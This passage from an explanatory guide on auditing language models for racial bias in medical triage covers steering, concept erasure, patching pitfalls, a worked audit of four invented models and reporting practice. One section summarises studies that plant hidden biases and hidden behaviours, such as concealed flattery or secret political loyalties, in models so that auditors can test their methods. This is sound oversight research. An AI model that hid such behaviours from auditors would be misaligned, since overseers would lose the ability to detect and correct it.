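Hu and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had linked to race affected the models' guesses. They reused the clinical sentences that only hint at race, from which Llama 3.1 8B had labelled most White patients Asian. Qwen2.5-7B's most common mistake was also to label White patients Asian, while Mistral-7B's was to label them Black. They then made the neurons for the wrongly chosen race push against that answer at five times their usual strength.

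When Hu and colleagues reversed neurons they had found using explicit mentions of race, the original wrong answer disappeared in all three models. Qwen then gave the correct answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Reversing neurons they had found using hints about race left some of the bias in place. They suggest that many parts of a model respond to such hints, so the rest of the network can compensate. Stronger interventions damaged the models. At 20 times the usual strength, 63% of Qwen's responses no longer named any of the races given as options.

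These results cover patients whom the models had misclassified. Steering a model away from "Asian" should also make it less likely to recognise patients who are Asian, so an auditor would need to check both groups. The researchers took the neurons from the last four layers and chose them partly because they promote words such as "Asian", so reversing them is close to blocking the word from the model's output. This might do little for a triage model that answers "Yes" or "No", because race may affect that answer in earlier layers. Hu and colleagues did not test diagnosis or treatment.

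### Erasing a direction

An auditor can remove the average difference between two groups instead of choosing neurons. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activations at one layer are (5, 6) for notes about Black patients and (2, 2) for notes about White patients. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of race is *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

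A note's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The Black average is at 7.8 and the White average at 2.8, so the midpoint *m* is 5.3. Erasure moves every note to the midpoint:

new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *m*)*u*

A Black patient's note at (6, 5) has position 7.6 along *u*. We move it back by 2.3, to (4.62, 3.16). A White patient's note at (1, 3) has position 3.0, and we move it forward by 2.3, to (2.38, 4.84). Both notes are now at 5.3 along *u*. Their positions at right angles to *u* have not changed, so the model can still distinguish the two patients in other ways.

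Both group averages are now (3.5, 4), so a linear probe trained on these notes can do no better than guessing. Askari and Golnari used a more refined method in their X-ray study, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which guarantees this result for the data used to fit it. But two groups with the same average can differ in spread. If one group's activations lie close to the average and the other's lie far from it, a probe with a curved boundary can still separate them.

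A cruder method sets the position to zero instead of the midpoint. In this example, that would move both notes well below the two averages, 2.8 and 7.8, and the later layers might not handle such activations properly.

### Erasure in hiring decisions

The best evidence that erasure can work comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates whose names signalled race and gender. The models showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. These gaps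 appeared in open models and in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's company description did not remove them.

For the open models, Karvonen and Marks calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented decisions, then moved the activations at every token and layer to the midpoint along each direction. This usually cut the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5.

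The method also worked when the only clue to race was a college alumni group. The models favoured members of groups from historically Black colleges, but a swap test alone could not show whether they were responding to race or to something else about the college. Erasing the race direction that the researchers had learned from different texts removed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. A medical auditor could use the same design to test whether a postcode affects the urgency a model assigns because the model infers race from it.

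The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In preliminary tests, setting the directions to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reported less consistent results with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were asked to decide on university and job applications. The study used distributed alignment search (DAS) rather than starting from group averages. DAS trains a set of directions until copying the values along them from one applicant's run to another's changes the decision as if the name had changed. For Gemma, the set had 500 of the 2,048 possible dimensions. The researchers then replaced every applicant's values in these dimensions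 with the average across races.

The bias score measures how much decisions vary across four races when qualifications are the same, from 0 (no variation) to 50. The table shows Gemma's results with directions learned from university applications.

| Where the researchers applied the directions | Bias score before | Bias score after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
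| University applications, same format | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
| Job applications | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| University applications, as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| University applications that state race | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

The directions found in university applications also worked in job applications, but not when the application was laid out as a bulleted list, where the bias score fell only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation, without trying to locate race, reduced the score almost as much, to 5.1. Deleting 500 random dimensions in the original format reduced it to 0, the best possible score, because Gemma rejected every applicant. For Llama, the method reduced bias by 32% in university applications but failed in job applications, and Llama's directions did not transfer usefully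 to other settings.

Gemma may also represent a stated race differently from one implied by a name. It accepted White applicants most often when names signalled race (62%) and least often when the application stated it (19%). Directions learned from names may therefore not capture the representation the model uses when a note contains the word "White".

The two studies used models of different sizes, found their directions in different ways and changed different numbers of layers. Any of these differences could explain why erasure was more reliable for Karvonen and Marks.

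### What carries over to medicine

The hiring results are another reason to run medical swap tests with the hospital's full prompt, including any realistic pressure on the decision. A model might treat Black and White patients alike when it rates each note alone, but not when the prompt adds that only three beds are free. An auditor who tests erasure should report, for each group, how often the model recommends a bed and how many urgent cases it misses, because a smaller gap between groups can simply mean that the model now gives everyone the same answer.

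Erasure is largely untested on medical decisions. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of interpretability as underexplored in biomedicine, and its experiments cover only groups of drugs. Erasing race may remove useful information from medical notes, where race is correlated with real differences in illness. This is less of a problem in hiring, because race should have no effect on the decision.

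None of these studies looked for insurance status. An auditor could calculate a direction for it from pairs of notes, one with "Insurance: none" and the other with "Insurance: commercial". Adding Medicare and Medicaid makes four groups, whose averages can differ along up to three directions, and the auditor would have to erase every direction along which they differ.

### When decisions are equal but activations are not

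A model can pass a swap test and still have activations that differ by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. The model approved 27.27% of the White applicants and 27.13% of the Black ones. Its decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White applicant and 10 the Black one, a split well within chance. Its confidence was also nearly the same for both groups.

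The average difference between the model's activations for Black and White applicants grew with each layer until the second-last, then almost vanished. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of the Black-minus-White difference to the activations for 32 White applicants whom the model had approved. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Subtracting multiples of the difference from the activations for rejected Black applicants changed few decisions. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering the activations in this way affected decisions about Black applicants more than decisions about White applicants.

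This is not reliance on race as defined here, because changing the applicant's name did not measurably change the decision. The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so a push 40 times as large is roughly 40% of their size, which no real pair of names would produce. The experiment shows that a large enough push in this direction can change the decision, but not that the model uses the much smaller difference it normally computes.

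As a control, the researchers steered with the average difference between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But this difference was also much smaller, so multiplying it by 40 produced a smaller steering vector. A fairer control would scale both differences to the same length.

Their experiments with prompts are more worrying. They had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective instruction told Gemma to favour applicants whose names and regions resembled those of successful past borrowers. Gemma then approved 37.6% of White applicants and 10.0% of Black ones, so in this case it clearly did rely on the names. In the other three searches, the gaps were 22, 8 and 2 points.

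The researchers also produced a strong bias by training 5,888 of the model's 12 billion weights on 500 pairs of applications. This result is weaker evidence of a hidden bias, because they trained the model to reject Black applicants. Similar training could probably make the model's decisions depend on almost anything it can read in an application.

Whether a model relies on race can therefore depend on its prompt and on any further training. A hospital that finds equal outputs but a strong internal difference has no reason to reject the model for that difference alone. It should repeat the swap test whenever someone rewrites the prompt or retrains the model. For example, an instruction to favour patients who are "likely to attend follow-up" could introduce a racial gap in the outputs.

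### When the intervention creates the effect

A patch can mislead even when the change it makes to the activations is not large. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number *x* and sets three internal units to (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output always equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always zero, so only the third unit carries *x* to the output.

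Say *x* is 1 in one run and 5 in another. An auditor copies activations from the second run into the first, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the real signal. But copying the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, the same as before the patch. The partial patch changed the output only because it used a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally 0.

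In a medical model, the unread unit could encode the patient's race. An auditor who patched along the wrong direction would then report that the model relies on race when it does not.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to predict the recipient's name in sentences where Mary and John go shopping and John gives away some milk. They used DAS to look for a direction in one layer's neurons that controls which name the model predicts. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching all the neurons in that layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect downstream, the effect of patching fell to 13.5%. An auditor can run both checks on any direction found in a layer's neurons.

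Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation of such cases in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the examples found in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which direction counts as the real one in the small network depends on the choice of coordinates.

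Auditors can avoid overstating an effect without settling this dispute. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Suppose that copying the whole activation at some layer shifts the logit difference by 0.4, but copying one learned direction shifts it by 1.2. The rest of the activation must then shift it by about −0.8, so the direction's larger effect does not mean that it captures race more cleanly.

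DAS is usually trained to find directions with a large effect, so it tends to find ones whose effect is larger than the model itself produces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the model's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. An auditor who reports the effect of a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place.

Large interventions need separate checks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those the model normally computes. This can be harmless, or it can make the intervention a poor guide to how the model normally works. Auditors should start at the natural strength, increase it gradually, report where the answer changes and check that the model still works. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered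 Llama 3.1 8B, the combined probability of its two permitted answers fell below 50% in the layers where steering had an effect, so its changed decisions are weak evidence of how it normally decides.

Patching can also miss a real dependence. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that normally inactive parts of a model can take over when someone disables another part. An auditor who patches one place and sees no change has therefore not ruled out that the model uses race.

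### Erasing illness along with race

Erasure can remove medical information if the two groups' notes also differ in illness. In the two-number example, suppose the second number represents kidney disease, which is more common among the hospital's Black patients. Erasure lowered this number from 5 to 3.16 for the Black patient and raised it from 3 to 4.84 for the White patient. The model would now treat the White patient as more likely to have kidney disease, although the notes indicate the opposite.

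The auditor can largely prevent this by calculating the direction from pairs of notes that differ only in the word for race. Each patient's kidney disease then appears in both versions and cancels out. If the model associates the word "Black" itself with kidney disease, the direction will still include that association, but the auditor would usually want to remove that too.

Even matched notes do not allow race to be erased completely, because a diagnosis that is more common in one group still reveals something about race. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) present a method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that is meant to stop any classifier, linear or nonlinear, from recovering an attribute. Their proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, and they warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

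Methods for removing a concept from a model's activations differ in how much other useful information they preserve. Simai and colleagues removed gender from a model's activations for short biographies until a classifier could guess it barely better than chance. Another classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time with their method, compared with 56% and 61% with two versions of a competing method.

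Complete erasure may not be necessary. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found only small fairness gaps in chest X-ray models that still strongly encoded demographic information. It also warns that removing this information can create new bias. A hospital that wants to use erasure should therefore compare missed cases in each group before and after erasure, and check that the model still responds to a creatinine of 3.5 in patients of every race.

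## Which test catches which fault: a worked audit

Suppose a hospital is considering four triage models, A to D. The hospital, models and numbers are invented, so we know the right verdict on each model from the start and can see which tests get it wrong.

Black and White patients at this hospital are equally ill, and 40% of each group need urgent care. Only 5% of notes state the patient's race. The phrase "no family doctor" appears in 60% of Black patients' notes and 20% of White patients' notes. Apart from the faults below, every model marks exactly the right patients as urgent.

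Model A marks patients as urgent 10 percentage points less often if the note contains the word "Black". Model B is unaffected by that word but has the same reduction for patients of either race whose notes contain "no family doctor". Model C underrates a symptom that 10% of Black patients and 1% of White patients have. Of the patients with this symptom, 40% need urgent care, but Model C marks only 10% of them as urgent, because it was trained on the decisions of nurses who did the same. Model D encodes race in its activations but does not use it.

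| Model | White patients marked urgent | Black patients marked urgent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 30% = 39.5% | 0.5 points |
| B | 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 30% = 38% | 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 30% = 34% | 4 points |
| C | 0.99 × 40% + 0.01 × 10% = 39.7% | 0.90 × 40% + 0.10 × 10% = 37% | 2.7 points |
| D | 40% | 40% | 0 |

### What each test finds

The outcome test needs a measure of which patients were really urgent. The table gives the test's result with two measures: the triage levels that nurses assigned and an independent review of what happened to each patient. The nurses' levels are accurate except in the audit of Model C, where they come from the nurses whose mistake the model learned.

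| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping "Black" and "White" | 10 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping "no family doctor" and "has a family doctor" | 0 | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome gap, judged by nurses' levels | 0.5 points | 4 points | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome gap, judged by independent review | 0.5 points | 4 points | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Linear probe for race | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
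| Erasing race from the activations | Removes the swap effect | Depends on why the phrase matters | No change | No change |

The race swap needs about 80 notes to find Model A's fault, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same note. An outcome test would need about 150,000 patients in each group to detect the 0.5-point gap reliably. The gap is small only because few notes mention race. When a note contains the word "Black", the model misses a quarter of the patients who need urgent care. If the hospital introduced a template that put race in every note, the gap would grow from 0.5 to 10 points without any change to the model.

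Model B passes the race swap. The phrase swap exposes it, but only if the auditor thinks of testing that phrase. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own method, which detects influence only from the proxies it is given. The outcome test does not depend on guessing the proxy, but it needs many patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of patients per group is about

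n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 38% and 34%, this gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.0016, or about 2,250.

Counting missed cases requires far fewer patients. Model B misses 2 of every 40 White patients who need urgent care (5%) and 6 of every 40 Black patients who do (15%). Detecting that 10-point gap takes about 140 urgent patients per group, which means reviewing about 340 patients in each. If the model missed another 20% of urgent patients in both groups for unrelated reasons, the audit would have to review about 810 patients per group. That is still far below 2,250, so establishing who needed care is worth the effort.

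Model C's fault is the hardest to detect. An auditor can easily see that it marks fewer Black patients as urgent, but the nurses' levels seem to justify this, since nurses also classified 37% of Black patients and 39.7% of White patients as urgent. Only the independent review shows that need was equal. Deleting the symptom from a note could change the model's answer, but that wouldn't reveal a fault, because a model should respond to symptoms. To judge whether it responds too weakly, an auditor needs to know how ill the patients really were.

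The probe is positive for all four models, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The phrase "no family doctor" alone predicts race with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.70 by He and colleagues' formula, so a probe can reach 0.70 on any model that encodes the phrase. If stated race were the only clue, the best possible AUC would be about 0.55, because 95% of notes don't state it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) advises auditors to count the texts that contain a marker before probing, since a more flexible classifier cannot make up for a rare marker.

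### What an internal test could add

An internal test adds little for Model A. Activation patching could show that the effect starts at the word "Black", but the swap test has already shown that the word matters. Erasure could give a false pass on ordinary notes, because it would raise the share of Black patients marked urgent only from 39.5% to 40%. The auditor should instead run it on the pairs of notes from the swap test. Erasure can also fail if the auditor removes the wrong features, which may be why most of the gaps remained when Ahsan and Wallace switched off racial latents.

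An internal test is most useful for Model B, because its fault has two possible explanations. The model may infer from "no family doctor" that the patient is probably Black and therefore lower the urgency, or it may treat the phrase itself as a sign of a minor complaint. To tell which, the auditor can erase race, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring tests, and repeat the phrase swap. If the 10-point effect nearly disappears, the model was probably inferring race. If it stays at 10 points, the phrase probably matters for another reason. The erasure test would then show no reliance on race as such, although Black patients would still be worse off by 4 points.

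No internal test can clear Model C. The auditor might find a sparse autoencoder latent for the symptom that has little effect on urgency, but the activations contain no information about how many of these patients later deteriorated. Erasing race would change nothing, which a vendor could wrongly present as proof of fairness.

Model D resembles the mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann studied, whose activations differed by race although its decisions hardly did. They could not trace the difference in activations to particular sparse autoencoder features. For such a model, a positive probe result and a change that appears only under very strong steering are both false alarms.

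### Testing the auditors with planted biases

The faults of a real model aren't known in advance, but researchers can train a known bias into a model and see whether an auditor finds it. In the closest study to a medical audit, *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical exam questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. In 163 versions, the bias was strong enough to use.

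The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. It read ten of the biased model's answers, could then question the model for up to 15 turns, and described the bias it suspected. A third model scored the description from 1 to 5. In some audits, the auditor could also use one of three tools that work on the biased model's internals. These were a sparse autoencoder, steering towards honesty, and a "Jacobian lens", which lists words that the activations make the model more likely to say.

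The auditor recognised the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. The models' answers followed the same pattern when they were prompted to reason step by step, citing race in 79% of the racially biased answers, sex in 44% of the sex-biased ones and age in only 9% of the age-biased ones. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 points. In one case, the steered model's output mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the question, and the auditor spent the whole audit on the theory that the model overprescribed lithium for bipolar disorder, without ever testing age.

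A fixed list of swaps would have included age regardless of what the model said about lithium. The auditor was also not thorough when it had no internal tools, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns. All 163 models were biased, so the study shows how often an auditor misses a bias but not how often it wrongly flags a fair model as biased.

Internal tools have also had mixed results in studies of other planted behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to hide behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified 35.5% of the behaviours. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with a tool that had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and fell to 22.3% with honesty steering. Sparse autoencoders helped little.

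Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules, such as when to buy a car. If a model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. If its explanations were missing or false, the best internal methods improved predictions of its decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods calculate how strongly the answer depends on each part of the input, so in a triage audit they might show that it depends on "no family doctor". Sparse autoencoders again gave no reliable benefit.

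Planted biases may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method and found that the original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and that this damage was related to how well one internal tool worked. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that models already had, rather than planting them, and asked an agent to predict which changes to the prompt would remove them. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' output often described both the relevant words and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other.

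None of these studies plants a fault like Model C's and compares swap, outcome and internal tests on it. *FairSelect* (2026) plants several kinds of bias in artificial clinical data, but uses them to test methods of correcting bias. A hospital can run a small version of the missing experiment itself. A colleague secretly adds an instruction to a copy of the prompt, such as "Give lower priority to patients with no family doctor", and the auditor tries to find the fault. If the audit misses it, a clean result on the real prompt is weak evidence that the prompt has no similar fault.

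### The order of an audit

The auditor should start with the tests that take the least work and complete the first four steps even after finding a fault, because a model can have several.

1. Write down the permitted uses of each attribute, the smallest difference that would matter, and the exact model, prompt and settings. Run the planted-fault exercise.
2. Measure the noise floor, then swap race, sex and insurance status in a random sample of notes and in a set of close cases. This step catches Model A.
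3. Search the hospital's notes for phrases that are more common in one group, and swap the ones that could matter most. This step catches Model B if the auditor picks the right phrase.
4. Run the model on past patients and compare missed cases between groups, using at least two measures of need. This step catches Model B even if the phrase search failed, and it catches Model C if one of the measures is independent of the nurses.
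5. Open the model only if a specific question remains, such as why "no family doctor" lowers the urgency.

An auditor who follows this order has no reason to probe Model D, and loses nothing by leaving it out.

A search through hundreds of phrases will also turn up some that seem to matter only by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a remedy for this problem in searches for what makes language models fail. It shuffles the errors at random, so that any pattern found must be false, and shows that confirming each finding on data set aside beforehand reduces false reports. A hospital can search half of its notes and test the promising phrases on the other half.

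Before running any swaps, the auditor knows how often each phrase appears in each group, so they should usually start with the phrases whose frequency differs most across groups.

### When two tests disagree

Two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

| Disagreement | Likely reasons | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The race swap finds an effect, but outcomes are equal | Few notes state race, or a proxy has the opposite effect | Treat the effect as a fault, and compare outcomes among notes that state race |
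| Outcomes differ, but the race swap finds nothing | A proxy, a difference in illness, or the cut-off | Compare patients with the same phrases and complaints, then swap any phrase that explains the gap |
| A gap appears with only one measure of need | Label bias in one of the measures | Have clinicians review the cases on which the measures differ |
| Only the probe is positive | The model encodes race without using it | Take no action now, but repeat the swaps after any change |
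| Steering changes the answers, but the swap does not | The push was too strong, or the cue was too weak | Steer at natural strength, and swap with stronger cues |

For Model A, comparing only the notes that state race would require about 350 such notes per group, which a hospital would find among about 7,000 patients per group. When results are split by phrase, Model B marks 30% of patients with no family doctor as urgent and 40% of those who have one, and both rates are the same for Black and White patients. The phrase therefore accounts for the whole gap between Black and White patients. This does not justify the gap, because patients with and without a family doctor are equally ill.

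*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) reports the disagreement between steering and swaps. It compared the two methods on court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models. In credit scoring, Llama 3.1 8B rated men as a bad risk only 0.7 points more often than women when the sex stated in the application was swapped, but 5.1 points more often under steering.

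The researchers then replaced the stated sex with first names. The gap was 4.3 points with names that Americans give to only one sex, so the first swap had missed a real effect. The gap shrank to 1.3 points when they included names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex, so its size depended heavily on the choice of names. The steering figure is also a slope (the change in the answer per unit of steering strength), so its size is hard to compare with a gap between real applications.

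In the court cases, the two results still conflicted. Stating that the defendant was Black rather than White made Llama convict about 14 points less often, while steering towards "Black" raised convictions by about 3 points. An auditor with such results should report both and give most weight to cues that appear in the text the model will receive.

### What an auditor with only an API can claim

An auditor with an API and no patient records can catch Model A, and can catch Model B if they guess the phrase. With records that include outcomes, the auditor can also catch Model C. Without the weights, nobody can distinguish Model D from a model that does not encode race, but the two treat patients identically.

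In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) audited 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups to measure how much internal access helps. Using more queries, up to 100 per audit, typically reduced the error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. Queries helped more because auditors can measure a gap in outputs directly from the outputs. That should also be true of language models, though the figures may not hold for them because these classifiers had just five inputs.

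Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance at detecting this. Access to the raw scores made detection easier, and access to the internal layers made it easier still. A hospital without such access can at least resend notes that its live system has already processed, and check that the API's answers differ from the live system's no more often than expected from the noise floor.

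An API audit supports only a narrow claim. Suppose that swapping "White" for "Black" in 400 notes makes the answer less urgent in 25 cases and more urgent in 23. The net shift is 0.5 points against Black patients, with a 95% interval from 3.9 points against them to 2.9 points in their favour. The auditor can say that this cue, in notes like these, has no effect as large as Model A's, but can't rule out a 3-point penalty or say that the model ignores race.

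### What to report

The report should allow another team to repeat the audit. It should state the model version, prompt, temperature, hosting company, exact cues, noise floor and how the auditor chose the cases. For each swap, it should give the number of changes in each direction. For each outcome test, it should give the number of missed cases in each group and the measure of need used. It should also list any tests the auditor did not run.

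Every report of "no difference" should state the smallest difference that the test could have detected. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 places, the largest that an earlier study had found. They could do so for hiring after collecting more data. In medical triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.232 places, so a penalty three times the size they were looking for was still possible.

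When an audit runs each note several times, the US standards agency NIST recommends using statistical models that group each case's runs and choosing the sample size by simulation, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations.

A hospital should not use a single bias score to choose between vendors. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten published or custom-made bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected bias related to occupation and gender, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. The direction of the bias also varied by test, with models mostly favouring women when forced to choose between candidates but tending to follow stereotypes in free writing. A hospital comparing two triage models should run its own cases on both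 and check for the faults that matter for its patients.

### When to repeat the audit

A new model version requires repeating the whole audit, including any internal tests, because probes and latents are specific to one set of weights. A change of prompt, temperature, numerical precision or hosting company requires a new noise floor and new swaps, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the floor depends on the settings as well as the model. The auditor should also rerun the past patients' notes, but the hospital can reuse the independent review of who needed urgent care for every later version, because that review describes the patients and not the model.

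Changes outside the model also matter, such as editing the template that puts race in every note. A campaign to register patients with family doctors would shrink Model B's gap but would not remove the model's penalty.

Vendors may also change a model without notice. A hospital can detect this by rerunning a fixed set of notes every month and comparing the answers with the previous month's. If the number of changed answers exceeds the noise floor, something has probably changed and the hospital should repeat the swaps. This check can miss a small shift, so the hospital should repeat the full set of swaps at least once a year even if the monthly answers look stable.
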